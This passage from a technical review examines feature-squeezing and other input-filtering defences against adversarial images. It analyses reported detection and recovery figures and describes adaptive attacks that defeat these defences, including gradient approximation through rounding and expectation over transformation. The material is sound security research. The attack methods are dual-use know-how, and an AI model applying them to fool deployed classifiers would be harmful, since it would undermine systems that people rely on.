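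| BIM | 56 | 52 | 45 | 60 |
| PGD | 40 | 54 | 35 | 67 |
| CW∞ | 73, 84 | 61, 73 | 59, 85 | 72, 89 |
| CW2 | 79, 84 | 65, 76 | 63, 87 | 75, 91 |
| CW0 | 84, 86 | 32, 50 | 5, 13 | 36, 84 |
| JSMA | 89, 74 | 47, 34 | 47, 32 | 67, 76 |
| Average | 71.5 | 52.5 | 45.3 | 68.6 |
| Unaltered images | 89.29 | 83.35 | 90.83 | 89.27 |

Wei and Liu conclude that the team defends better than the individual filters, but their CIFAR-10 figures do not support this, because the median alone has a higher average. With only 100 images, that three-point gap could be chance, but the first CW0 result, where the median recovers 84% of the images and the team 36%, could not. A majority vote of these three filters could label at most 32 + 5 = 37% of those images correctly, so the team's result was close to the maximum possible.

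By the same argument, the team should score at most 50 + 13 = 63% for the least likely class, but it scored 84%. Ranking by distance may have let the median prevail more often in this case. The figures may also include images that the system flagged and did not label.

The row for unaltered images gives a rough test of whether the three filters err independently. If they did, a majority vote would be right on 96.0% of these images, more than the classifier achieves without any filter. The team reached 89.27%, no better than the median filter alone. Its rule differs from a majority vote, but the gap of almost seven points suggests that the filters largely fail on the same images.

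On ImageNet, a majority vote over three filters did much better than any of them alone. The filters were a 3×3 median filter, a 9-degree rotation and a 6-degree rotation in the opposite direction. The vote recovered an average of 80.2% of the images over nine attacks, while the best single filter, the 6-degree rotation, averaged 66.6%. The three filters are about equally good, with averages between 63.7% and 66.6%, and none of them does very badly against an attack that another handles well. Against CW0 with the most likely target, they recovered 79%, 69% and 72% of the images individually, and the vote recovered 87%.

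Part of this gain comes from how the figures were counted. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2019) had already reported on the same team of models in *Cross-Layer Strategic Ensemble Defense Against Adversarial Examples*, where they counted an attack as defeated if the system either restored the right label or flagged the image. Their total of 83.5% consists of 72.7% repaired and 10.8% flagged. The 2020 paper's scores for individual attacks match those totals, so they apparently include flagged images too, even though they are labeled as accuracy in the table heading.

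A single filter never flags an image, so it can be compared with the team only on the share of images given the correct label. The 6-degree rotation averages 69.1% over the eight attacks in the 2019 table, so the team's lead on this measure is about four points instead of fourteen.

The total of 83.5% also seems to come from a copying error. The 2019 table lists the team at 75% against FGSM and 53% against BIM. Elsewhere in the same paper, 75% is the team's clean accuracy, and the results for FGSM and BIM are 53% and 64%. With those values, the average over the eight attacks is 82.1%. The text of the paper gives another average, 79.7%.

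Wei and colleagues also ran the largest-distance rule on the same three ImageNet filters, so the two approaches can be compared directly. In the table, "defeated" means repaired or flagged, and false alarms are given as a share of the unaltered images that the system had labelled correctly.

| Rule | Filters | Attacks defeated (%) | Labels repaired (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ranking by distance and confidence | 3×3 median, two rotations | 83.5 | 72.7 | 3.0 |
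| largest distance above 1.693 | 3×3 median, two rotations | 80.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| largest distance above 1.5 | 3×3 median, two rotations | 84.3 | 0 | 10.0 |
| largest distance above 0.5 | 3×3 median, two rotations | 96.6 | 0 | 59.0 |
| largest distance above 1.254 | 5-bit, 2×2 median, non-local means | 79.5 | 0 | 5.5 |

At a similar false alarm rate, the two rules defeat about the same share of attacks, and the ranking rule also restores the right label in most cases. This result is the best evidence here for combining labels, at least for filters of similar strength. The last row uses the squeezers that Xu and colleagues chose for ImageNet. Wei and colleagues say such thresholds are set using adversarial examples, which does not match the 2018 method.

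### Adding different classifiers

Errors overlap less if the voters are different classifiers. Wei and Liu attacked a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and tested five ResNets, which have a different structure, on the resulting images. Without any filter, each ResNet alone labelled between 64% and 68% of them correctly, because many perturbations built for one network do not fool another.

To choose a team, they measured how much two classifiers agree beyond chance, using the kappa statistic:

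κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two classifiers agree on 60% of the images and would agree on 20% by chance, κ is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. A value of 1 means they always agree, and a value near 0 means they agree no more often than by chance. Wei and Liu look for teams with low κ whose members are all accurate on unaltered images.

Among teams of three ResNets, the one with the lowest average κ defeated 87.1% of the attacks on average. A team of all five defeated 83.7%, and another team of three defeated 79.6%. These totals again include flagged images. The result for five shows that adding voters does not necessarily improve an ensemble. In the horse example, one attack led two ResNets to label the image "cat", so a team containing both returned "cat", although its third member had labelled it correctly. The team chosen by κ returned "horse".

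Filters and additional classifiers can complement each other. Against CW0 with the most likely target, the best team of ResNets defeated 73% of the attacks, 70% by restoring the label. When Wei and Liu first passed the images through the median filter, rotation and non-local means, the team defeated 98%, 92% by restoring the label. The same three filters had reached only 36% with the DenseNet alone. The combination requires more computation, since every additional classifier has to process every filtered copy, and the defender needs several trained networks instead of one.

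On unaltered ImageNet images, Wei and Liu's best team of classifiers gave the correct label to only 67.0%, slightly fewer than the 69.5% that the target MobileNet labelled correctly by itself. Wei and Liu credit the team with 80.5% and present this as an improvement in accuracy, but that figure includes the 13.5% of images that the team flagged. Flagging a doubtful image may be better than mislabelling it, but someone then has to deal with the flagged images.

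### Votes over words and random noise

Some defences for text also vote over altered copies of the input. Morimoto and colleagues describe one called randomized substitution and vote (RS&V), which makes several versions of a sentence by replacing words with synonyms, runs the classifier on each and takes the majority label. If this label differs from the one for the input sentence, RS&V treats the sentence as adversarial and returns the majority label as the corrected one. Otherwise, it accepts the sentence as unaltered. All versions come from the same random procedure, so they should be about equally reliable, whereas a median filter and a rounding filter are not under an L0 attack.

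Randomized smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, and returns the label that the classifier predicts most often. If that label wins the vote by a wide enough margin, the defender can calculate an L2 distance within which no perturbation can change the result, at a chosen level of statistical confidence. This holds whatever the attacker knows about the defence. The proof depends on the distribution of the noise, so a vote over a few fixed filters such as rounding and blurring has no such guarantee.

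## Later tests against attackers who do not know the defence

Xu and colleagues tested feature squeezing on classifiers and attacks they had chosen. Other groups later ran the same or similar filters on their own models, again with attackers who did not know about the defence. Detection rates were similar on digits but much lower on colour images.

### Eight detectors on four datasets

Aldahdooh and colleagues compared eight detectors on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet. SVHN contains about 99,000 colour photographs of digits from house numbers, and Tiny-ImageNet contains 110,000 pictures of 64 × 64 pixels in 200 classes. The classifiers correctly labelled 98.73% of unaltered images on MNIST, 89.11% on CIFAR-10, 94.98% on SVHN and 65% on Tiny-ImageNet. All the attacks were untargeted.

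For feature squeezing, they used the squeezers that Xu and colleagues chose for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and used the CIFAR-10 squeezers on the other two colour datasets as well. They used half of the test images to set the threshold, aiming for a 5% false positive rate. The table shows the average detection rate over 17 to 19 attack settings per dataset, with the false positive rate in brackets, both as percentages.

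| Detector | What it examines | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | change in the prediction after filtering | 94.6 (5.3) | 43.9 (5.1) | 35.1 (5.1) | 28.6 (5.3) |
| MagNet, detector only | how badly an autoencoder rebuilds the image | 78.7 (0.2) | 10.1 (0.8) | 40.4 (0.5) | 1.2 (0.9) |
| NIC | activity in each layer of the classifier | 99.8 (10.1) | 78.7 (10.1) | 85.7 (10.0) | 100 (10.1) |
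| LID | distances to neighbouring examples | 76.1 (1.2) | 67.1 (10.0) | 58.5 (10.8) | 45.9 (8.1) |
| NSS | statistics typical of natural photographs | 77.2 (0) | 47.9 (6.6) | 54.2 (0.5) | 44.8 (21.9) |
| KD+BU | density of similar training images, and the classifier's uncertainty | 53.0 (2.3) | 46.3 (3.9) | 48.7 (8.6) | 30.6 (1.9) |
| SFAD | confidence of extra classifiers attached to inner layers | 90.0 (10.8) | 51.7 (10.9) | 49.8 (11.0) | 35.5 (16.4) |
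| DNR | the same, with a simpler type of classifier | 67.2 (10.0) | 27.2 (10.0) | 34.5 (10.0) | – |

Aldahdooh and colleagues' results for feature squeezing are consistent with the original paper on MNIST, where Xu and colleagues detected 98.15% of successful attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detection rate is about half the 84.53% measured in 2018, although Aldahdooh and colleagues call their results consistent with the original paper.

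Feature squeezing had the second-highest detection rate on MNIST, but the sixth-highest on CIFAR-10 and the seventh-highest on SVHN. The ranking is rough because the false positive rates differ. NIC detected the most attacks on every dataset, but it also raised about twice as many false alarms as feature squeezing. LID and KD+BU had an advantage because they were trained on examples of the same attack they were tested on. SFAD is Aldahdooh and colleagues' own method.

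On SVHN, though, NSS and MagNet both detected more attacks than feature squeezing, with about a tenth of the false alarms. NSS had been trained on PGD attacks, but MagNet, like feature squeezing, needs only unaltered images.

### Which attacks escape detection

The detection rates behind these averages vary widely between attacks. The next table gives feature squeezing's rates, in percent, for some of the attacks on colour images. The L∞ budgets are in steps out of 255, and the L2 budgets use pixel values between 0 and 1.

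| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2 budget 0.5 | 45.4 | 37.6 | 51.8 |
| PGD, L∞ budget 8 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 9.7 |
| PGD, L∞ budget 16 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| FGSM, L∞ budget 8 | 29.3 | 47.5 | 23.0 |
| FGSM, L∞ budget 16 | 35.3 | 51.9 | 23.9 |
| CW∞ | 56.2 | 67.0 | 24.8 |
| DeepFool | 39.2 | 62.3 | 37.0 |
| JSMA | 78.2 | 93.1 | 28.7 |
| HopSkipJump | 84.2 | 94.4 | 48.9 |
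| Square attack | 17.8 | 74.8 | 25.7 |
| Rotation and shift | 22.5 | 32.6 | 25.5 |

With a budget of 16 steps, PGD evades detection almost completely. On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged 0.2% of these images but 5.07% of unaltered ones, so squeezing changed the predictions less on attacked images than on unaltered ones. Like BIM, PGD uses its whole budget to raise the classifier's error, so a large budget probably makes the classifier so confident in the wrong label that a mild filter cannot change the prediction. FGSM takes a single step, and doubling its budget did not lower the detection rate.

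In the 2018 tests, BIM changed CIFAR-10 pixels by less than about 3 steps, and the joint detector caught 55% of the successful attacks. Aldahdooh and colleagues let BIM change pixels by up to 8 or 16 steps, and detection fell to 8.7% and 0.3%, respectively. Leaving out the BIM and PGD attacks with L∞ budgets raises their average CIFAR-10 detection rate from 43.9% to 55.2%, still far below the overall 2018 figure.

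Aldahdooh and colleagues explain the misses by saying that the squeezers only suit small distortions. This fits the results for HopSkipJump, which searches for the smallest change that works and was the easiest of these attacks to detect. The explanation may also fit DeepFool, even though it is designed to make small changes. MagNet, which reacts to heavy distortion, flagged 57% of the DeepFool images on CIFAR-10 but less than 1% of the HopSkipJump images, so this version of DeepFool probably altered the images quite strongly.

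Two of the attacks add little that the filters can remove. One only rotates and shifts the picture, so it adds no specks or haze. The other, the square attack, changes the colour of whole squares, and a 2×2 median filter leaves the new colour unchanged wherever the filter's window lies entirely inside a square. Both attacks need only the classifier's outputs, so hiding the network's weights would not prevent them.

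Attackers without access to the classifier can create adversarial images using a second network trained for the same task. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 46.4% of PGD images made this way with a perturbation budget of 8, compared with 8.2% of those made using the classifier itself. The average detection rate across all attacks hardly changed, at 44.5%.

### Rounding and other transformations on ImageNet

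A system that filters every image relies on the label of the squeezed copy, which a detector can ignore. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo and colleagues compared rounding to 3 bits with four other transformations, using a ResNet-50 that correctly labels about 76% of unaltered ImageNet photographs.

- Cropping takes 30 random pieces of 90 × 90 pixels, enlarges each to full size and averages the predictions.
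- JPEG compression stores the image at quality 75 out of 100.
- Total variance minimisation drops about half of the pixel values at random and builds a smooth image that fits the rest.
- Quilting rebuilds the image from 5 × 5 patches, chosen for their similarity from a million patches of unaltered photographs.

The attacks were untargeted versions of FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and CW2. A network trained on ordinary photographs correctly labelled 40% to 60% of the attacked images when the researchers averaged over crops, and 30% to 40% when they used total variance minimisation or quilting. The paper presents the rounding results only as graphs.

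Cropping had an advantage because the network had already seen random crops in training. Guo and colleagues therefore trained new networks on rounded, compressed, smoothed or quilted images, and tested them on the attacked images made for the old network. All the transformations then worked much better. Even if a filter removes the perturbation, it can fail because the classifier does not recognise filtered images. Retraining fixes that problem, but it means changing the classifier, which feature squeezing avoids.

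The new networks were also harder to fool because the attacker had built the images for a different network. When Guo and colleagues attacked the retrained networks directly, still without using the transformations in the attack, rounding and JPEG compression became weak defences. Networks with cropping, total variance minimisation or quilting labelled up to half of the attacked images correctly. They suspect that randomness makes these three defences stronger, since rounding changes the same image the same way every time. Attackers who knew the transformations later defeated these defences too.

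The study also tested averaging over different transformations, which is similar to the voting rules for squeezed copies, and found that it helped only slightly. Across the four attacks, a ResNet-50 retrained for quilting correctly classified an average of 65.1% of the attacked images made for the old network. Adding total variance minimisation raised this to 65.3%, and adding random crops as well raised it to 66.5%. Replacing ResNet-50 with Inception-v4 gave 71.0%, although Inception-v4 is also more accurate on unaltered photographs.

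### Rounding as a baseline in 2026

Rounding to 3 bits also did badly when Yue, Zhang and colleagues tested it in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026). The paper's own filter is based on the retina, where electrical connections called gap junctions let current flow between neighbouring light-sensitive cells. The filter simulates a grid of these cells, one per pixel, for 300 milliseconds. Current flows between neighbours in proportion to their voltage difference, which smooths the image, and each cell's peak voltage becomes the new pixel value.

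Yue and colleagues converted CIFAR-10 to greyscale and trained three types of network on filtered copies of the images. They did the same with copies rounded to 3 bits and copies compressed as JPEGs at quality 75, the settings Guo and colleagues had used. They attacked the networks with FGSM, using a step of 0.015 (about 4/255), and PGD, using a limit of 0.03 (about 8/255). The attacker knew the trained network but computed the perturbation without the filter.

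| Defence | Accuracy under FGSM (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-bit rounding or JPEG compression | about 20 | about 10 |
| Retina filter, ResNet-50 | 56.9 | 47.5 |
| Retina filter, VGG19 | 70.9 | 68.4 |
| Retina filter, Inception-V3 | 56.0 | 43.6 |

With ten classes, random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so rounding offered almost no protection against PGD. The FGSM result is close to the 21% that Xu and colleagues measured with a 4-bit filter on colour images, but this may be a coincidence, because the images, networks and bit depths differ and Xu and colleagues did not retrain their classifier on rounded images.

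Yue and colleagues also added random black and white pixels to the training images. This raised accuracy with the retina filter by about 20 points on average, while accuracy with rounding and JPEG compression rose only a little or fell. The retina filter's lead disappeared when the attacker also calculated the gradient through the filter, so it is not a safe replacement.

### Restoring the label of a detected image

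Morimoto and colleagues compared re-attacking, their way of recovering the label of a flagged image, with four simpler transformations and a method that Ching-Yu Kao and colleagues published in 2022. Kao's method uses explanation techniques to find the regions the classifier relied on, then edits or removes them. The table shows how often, in percent, each method restored the right label after untargeted attacks.

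| Method | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, BIM (L2) | CIFAR-10, BIM (L∞) | CIFAR-10, CW2 | MNIST, range over the same attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur of the whole image | 27.9 | 27.1 | 32.2 | 27.7 | 38.9–61.6 |
| JPEG compression | 9.3 | 0 | 5.1 | 40.4 | 0–11.1 |
| Replacing random pixels with black | 19.0 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 25.0 | 26.0–32.0 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 45.5 | 44.6 | 61.7 | 73.1 | 50.0–76.0 |
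| Editing the regions the classifier relied on | 58.1 | 61.6 | 72.9 | 93.6 | 88.9–97.2 |
| Re-attacking with FGSM | 99.0 | 99.7 | 100 | 100 | 99.6–100 |

Morimoto and colleagues ran only the re-attack themselves. They took the other figures from Kao's paper, and could not reproduce its exact images or network weights. Small differences between the rows therefore mean little, but the gap between blurring and re-attacking is too wide to be explained by different images and weights alone.

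Gaussian blur is the closest method in the comparison to a squeezer. The comparison did not include bit-depth reduction, the median filter, non-local means or a vote over squeezed copies.

The Gaussian blur's 27% to 32% on CIFAR-10 is not comparable with the 77% that the 2×2 median filter reached in 2018, because four of the eleven attacks in 2018 were L0 attacks and Kao's comparison has none. L0 attacks leave isolated specks, which a median filter removes well. Against FGSM, the median filter recovered only 38%, ten points more than the Gaussian blur.

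The choice of attacks does not explain the whole difference, since the median filter recovered 83% to 87% of the CW2 images and the Gaussian blur 28%. The CW2 attacks of 2018 were targeted and those in the blur test were not, but untargeted attacks usually need smaller changes, which should be easier to undo. The strength of the blur may matter more. The blur's results are almost the same for all four attacks, as one would expect if it removed so much detail that the classifier could no longer recognise most pictures, regardless of the attack. The classifiers also differ, and networks vary widely in how well they handle blurred images. A fair comparison would test both filters on the same attacked images with the same classifier, and also report accuracy on unaltered images.

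### How re-attacking works

Many attacks stop soon after the image has crossed the border into the wrong class. A small push away from the wrong class can then take it back across. The defender calculates the gradient of the loss for the label the classifier gives now, which is the wrong one, and changes the image so that this loss rises:

x″ = x′ + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(g(x′), y′)).

Here x′ is the adversarial image, y′ is its current label and x″ is the re-attacked image. This is the FGSM formula with the wrong label in place of the right one. The defender increases ε until the label changes, then returns the new label. The method requires no training, and the defender does not need to know the original image or its label.

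On CIFAR-10, the CW attack changed images by an average L2 distance of 0.157. Re-attacking them with FGSM restored nearly all the labels with a change of only 0.0028, less than 2% of that distance. LocalSearch, which changes a few pixels at a time using only the classifier's outputs, made much larger changes, averaging 5.76. A re-attack of 0.035 restored the label in 91% of those cases.

The re-attack can restore the right class without reversing the original perturbation. Morimoto and colleagues measured how closely it did so, on a scale where 1 means exactly opposite to the perturbation and 0 means at a right angle to it. For LocalSearch on CIFAR-10 the value was 0.001, so the re-attack left nearly all of the perturbation in place. They suggest that such an image sits in a small pocket of the wrong class that extends into the region of the right one, so many directions lead back to the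 right class.

They found further support for this idea by adapting RS&V, the defence for text that takes a majority vote over sentences with replaced words. Their version adds random noise to 25 copies of each image and returns the most common label. If the border near an adversarial image were flat, the noise would move a copy across it only about half the time. But with noise of L2 size 1, which moves a CIFAR-10 image about as far as rounding to 4 bits does, the vote restored the right label for 80% of the BIM images and 82% of the CW images on that dataset.

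The vote's accuracy depended heavily on the attack and the amount of noise. With noise of the same size, the vote restored the label for only 57% of the FGSM images and 17% of the LocalSearch images. With noise ten times as large, it was right for no more than 15% of the images from any attack. The copies were all made with the same random procedure, so this test does not show how well a vote over different squeezers would work.

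### Where re-attacking fails

Targeted attacks can move an image into a class that does not border the correct one. Morimoto and colleagues ranked the classes by the probability the classifier gave them for the original image, and aimed attacks at the classes ranked second to fifth.

| FGSM aimed at | MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| second-ranked label | 98–99 | 96–97 | 92 |
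| third-ranked label | 30 | 27 | 39 |
| fourth-ranked label | 16 | 15 | 24–25 |
| fifth-ranked label | 17 | 12 | 14–16 |

The ranges cover re-attacks with FGSM, BIM and DeepFool. FGSM moves in a straight line, so it must go much further to reach a lower-ranked class. On CIFAR-10, its average L2 change grew from 1.06 for the second-ranked label to 9.18 for the fifth. The re-attack may then enter a third class in between or move away from the correct one. BIM approaches the same targets in small steps, and re-attacking still restored 85% to 89% of its images aimed at the fifth-ranked label.

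Xu and colleagues aimed many of their attacks at the least likely class, a harder target that Morimoto and colleagues did not test. The BIM attacks in the re-attack tests also changed the images only slightly, with an average L2 change of 0.27 on CIFAR-10, while the 8-step budget in Aldahdooh and colleagues' comparison allows up to 1.74. The success rates near 100% may therefore not hold for attacks that push an image far past the border between classes.

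Re-attacking also needs a detector to keep unaltered images away from it. It continues until the label changes, so it gives a correctly labelled image a wrong label. Morimoto and colleagues used A²D, a detector that flags images whose label an attack can change unusually easily. One version flagged 95.3% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, and re-attacking brought the share of attacked images with the right label to 90.4%. But it also flagged 14.3% of the unaltered images, which then received wrong labels. A stricter version reduced this loss to 3.6%, but the share of attacked images with the right label fell to about 74%.

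Feature squeezing could supply the alarms instead, though Morimoto and colleagues did not test this combination.

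## Attackers who know the defence

In the preceding tests, the attackers targeted only the classifier. An adaptive attacker also knows the squeezers, the threshold and the rule that combines the predictions, and looks for an image that defeats all of them at once. Researchers have built such images since 2017, and disagree mainly about how much the attacker has to change the original image.

### What the attacker has to achieve

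| Design | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|
| one filter on every input | the squeezed copy gets a wrong label |
| joint detector | the original image gets a wrong label and every squeezed prediction stays within the threshold distance of the original one |
| majority vote | more than half of the squeezed copies get the same wrong label |

Getting past the joint detector can also be enough to win the vote. Suppose the classifier gives the altered image a wrong label whose probability leads every other class by at least *m*. A squeezed copy can get a different label only if another class catches up, so the wrong label's loss in probability and the other class's gain must add up to at least *m*. The L1 distance includes both changes, so it is also at least *m*. If the threshold is smaller than *m*, every copy that passes the detector still has the wrong label, and a vote over these copies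 returns it unanimously.

For example, if the wrong label has a probability of 0.60 and the runner-up has 0.30, the smallest shift that makes them equal moves 0.15 from one to the other, which is a distance of 0.30. A detector with a threshold of 0.20 would flag that copy.

The MNIST threshold is 0.0029, so when an adversarial digit passes the detector, the vote also returns the wrong label unless the top two classes are almost tied. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet the thresholds are above 1, which is more than the largest possible gap between the top two class probabilities. An image can therefore pass the detector even if squeezing changes its label, so a vote can still correct a wrong label that the detector accepted.

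The vote is easier to beat in another way, because the attacker only has to fool more than half of the voters. With rounding, a median filter and non-local means on CIFAR-10, the attacker can ignore the median filter and fool the other two. The CW0 attack did this in 2018, although it wasn't designed to.

Stopping the system from answering is easier than making it give a wrong answer. An attacker can trigger the detector with one large distance, or prevent a majority by causing enough disagreement between the copies. This may be sufficient if the picture shows a stop sign, since the system would then fail to identify it.

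### Attacks on a single filter

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He and colleagues used an optimiser, a program that adjusts the image step by step to lower a score. The score was

‖x′ − x‖² + c · J(x′),

where ‖x′ − x‖² is the squared L2 size of the perturbation, J is a penalty that falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label, and *c* sets the balance between them. They sampled 100 test images from MNIST and 100 from CIFAR-10, and attacked those that the classifier labelled correctly. Any wrong label counted as a success.

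The median filter was easy to include in the search. It copies one of the values in its window, so a small change to that pixel passes through, and the optimiser can calculate which pixels affect the result. Rounding usually blocks small changes, so the researchers ran the optimiser on the classifier without the rounding step. They then rounded each intermediate image and kept the one closest to the original that still fooled the classifier.

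The table shows the average L2 size of the successful perturbations. Every attack in it succeeded on all the images.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| rounding (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| 2×2 median | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Rounding to 1 bit nearly tripled the change that the attack needed on MNIST, to an average L2 size of 3.86, equal to turning about 15 black pixels fully white. Only coarse rounding helped. At 2 bits the average was 1.69, and from 3 to 7 bits it stayed between 1.33 and 1.44, about the same as without a filter.

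The median filter hardly increased the perturbation an attacker needed, and a 5×5 median on MNIST reduced it to 0.612. A filter that large probably destroys so much of a digit that the classifier is already close to an error. On CIFAR-10, the 2×2 median had restored the correct label for 77% of the images from static attackers, but it was no better than having no filter against an attacker who included it in the search for a perturbation.

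### The combined detector

He and colleagues then attacked the 2017 version of the detector, which smoothed images with a 2×2 median filter. The optimiser pushed the original and the smoothed copy towards a wrong label at the same time. The search did not use the rounded copy, but the researchers kept an image only if the largest distance between any two of the three predictions was below 0.3076, the threshold Xu and colleagues had used for MNIST.

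This attack also succeeded on every image. On MNIST it needed a perturbation of 4.76 on average, 23% more than for 1-bit rounding alone. On CIFAR-10 it needed 0.601, equivalent to changing every colour value by just under 3 steps out of 255. The detector's score, which is meant to be higher for adversarial images, averaged 0.168 for the adversarial CIFAR-10 images and 0.225 for the unaltered ones.

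On CIFAR-10, defeating the detector took a smaller change than defeating the 3-bit filter alone (0.945), which is odd because the detector contains that filter. Some of the images may have passed the detector with only a narrow lead for the wrong label, so that rounding restored the right label without changing the model's output enough to be detected. Otherwise, the search on the single filter missed closer adversarial examples, and 0.945 overstates the protection that rounding gives.

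The closest He and colleagues came to attacking a majority vote over squeezed copies was their attack on a defence by Mahdieh Abbasi and Christian Gagné, which combines a general classifier with specialists, each trained on a subset of the classes. The system returns the general classifier's answer if all the specialists responsible for that answer agree, and otherwise takes a majority vote. Abbasi and Gagné hoped that no attacker could fool all the classifiers at once. On MNIST, the attack added up the penalties of all the classifiers that could name the target class, and made them agree on it for every image. The average perturbation was 2.50, or 81% more than for a single classifier. These voters were separately trained networks, so a vote by one classifier on several filtered copies would probably be no harder to defeat.

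Another experiment in the paper suggests why adding defences helps so little. The researchers combined three unrelated detectors on CIFAR-10 and flagged an image if any of them did. The perturbation needed to evade them all rose from 0.11 to 0.18. Between 18% and 96% of images built to evade one detector also evaded another, depending on the pair.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner reached a similar conclusion about ten other proposals. They found that many failed even against attackers unaware of them, and that properties researchers had believed to be intrinsic to adversarial examples were not.

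### The reply from the University of Virginia

Xu and colleagues obtained the attack code and ran it on their own MNIST classifier and their 2018 detector, whose threshold is about a hundredth of 0.3076. The attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label counted as success, 44% when it targeted the next class and 24% when it targeted the least likely class. They attributed the lower rates to the different classifier and the much stricter threshold. They did not test the colour detectors because they had no version of non-local means that worked with the attack.

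They objected mainly to the size of the changes. In the successful images, the largest change to any pixel averaged between 0.79 and 0.89, most of the way from black to white. They argued that an attacker with no limit can always produce some image that gets a wrong label, but that people may find the image suspicious or unrecognisable. They therefore clipped the perturbations so that no pixel changed by more than 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, and the success rates fell to 1%, 0% and 0%.

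These low rates are weak evidence of robustness, because the attack was not designed for the cap. It kept the L2 size small, which allows a few large changes, and clipping then cut those changes down. An attacker who knew of the cap would have spread the perturbation over more pixels. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an L2 size of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, three times the 2.80 that the untargeted attack used on average. BIM and PGD search within a per-pixel cap like this one, but the reply did not adapt either of them to the detector.

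Some of the resistance on MNIST is probably real, because a change of 0.3 can push only a digit's few grey pixels across the 1-bit filter's cutoff. Using only those pixels, the attacker must make the rounded copy agree almost perfectly with the wrong label. How often that is possible is unknown. Attackers do not face this obstacle with colour images.

The success rates without a cap on the changes suggest that the search was weak. With no cap, the attacker could submit an ordinary picture of another digit, which the detector accepts about 96% of the time, so a good attack should succeed far more often than 24%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists such a shortfall among five signs that a defence hinders the search for adversarial examples without removing them.

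Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that these five signs do not cover every case. A defence that shows none of them may still seem robust only because the attack's search failed, so the list can only give reasons to doubt a defence.

Xu and colleagues also point out that the adaptive attack takes about 20 seconds per digit, roughly 60 times as long as the ordinary CW2 attack. Athalye and colleagues reject this kind of argument, saying that if two defences fail against perturbations of the same size, the one that takes longer to attack is no more robust.

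### A random cutoff

Xu and colleagues proposed making the squeezers unpredictable. An attacker must know the exact filter to run the search, so a defender could use a cryptographic random number generator to set, for example, the cutoff of the 1-bit filter or the regions that the median filter smooths.

One test drew the cutoff at random from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.0625. A pixel that an attacker raises to 0.51 always becomes white under the fixed cutoff, but stays black about 44% of the time under the random one. A pixel raised to 0.60 stays black only about 5% of the time, so an attacker can overcome most of the effect of the random cutoff by making larger changes.

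| MNIST detector and attack, no cap on changes | Any wrong label (%) | Next class (%) | Least likely class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed cutoff, attack on that cutoff | 68 | 44 | 24 |
| random cutoff, attack on 0.5 only | 17.0 | 16.2 | 7.6 |
| random cutoff, attack on 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together | 46.5 | 34.5 | 28.5 |

When the attack took three cutoffs into account, it recovered more than half of the lost success for untargeted attacks. Attacks targeting the least likely class did slightly better than the original attack had against the fixed cutoff. The perturbations also grew, from an average L2 size of 2.80 to 3.63 for untargeted attacks, and many of the resulting digits looked suspicious or were unreadable.

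Three fixed cutoffs only roughly approximate a whole distribution. Athalye and colleagues examined a defence that resizes each photograph by a random amount and pads it at random positions. The researchers who proposed it had attacked a small set of fixed patterns together, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 32.8%, and had dismissed an attack on the full range as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack on fixed patterns had overfitted to them. They lowered the average penalty over fresh random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation, and accuracy fell to 0%. They counted an attack on an image as successful only if the defended classifier mislabelled the image ten times out of ten. A random cutoff could fail in the same way, though neither group tested expectation over transformation on it.

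### Why rounding hides the gradient

As a pixel's value rises, the output of a rounding filter stays constant and then jumps to the next level. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. An attacker who calculates the gradient through the filter multiplies the classifier's gradient by this slope and gets zero for every pixel. The gradient therefore doesn't show the attacker how to change the image, even though images that would fool the classifier still exist.

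Athalye and colleagues call this a shattered gradient. Their answer is to use the real filter when computing the prediction, but to pretend that it did nothing when computing the gradient. In symbols, for a classifier *f* and a filter *s*,

∇ₓ f(s(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at s(x).

The approximation works because a filter meant to preserve the picture changes it only slightly. When the input to a rounding filter rises from one level to the next, the output rises by the same amount, so the assumed slope of 1 is right on average. Individual steps of the search are inaccurate, and it may need more steps, but the errors tend to average out.

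The group used this method against bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, two of the five transformations that Guo and colleagues had proposed as defences for ImageNet. For cropping, they averaged over random crops instead, and for total variance minimisation and quilting they combined both techniques. Each attack tried to make the classifier choose a randomly selected wrong class. Accuracy under the strongest of the five defences fell to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget that Guo and colleagues had considered.

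Warren He and colleagues found another way round the zero gradient. They replaced each pixel with a set of probabilities, one for each permitted level, and let the optimiser adjust those smoothly. Every image found this way is already rounded, so the filter does not change it. On CIFAR-10 at 3 bits the average perturbation was 2.32. Rounding the original images alone moves them by 2.27, so it accounts for nearly all of that. The simpler search had found examples much closer to the originals, at 0.945.

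These results weaken an argument in the 2018 paper. Xu and colleagues criticised MagNet because an attacker can calculate a gradient through the whole defence, whereas their own rounding filter prevents this. But an attacker needs some extra computation without the gradient, and removing it does not move the borders between classes further from the images.

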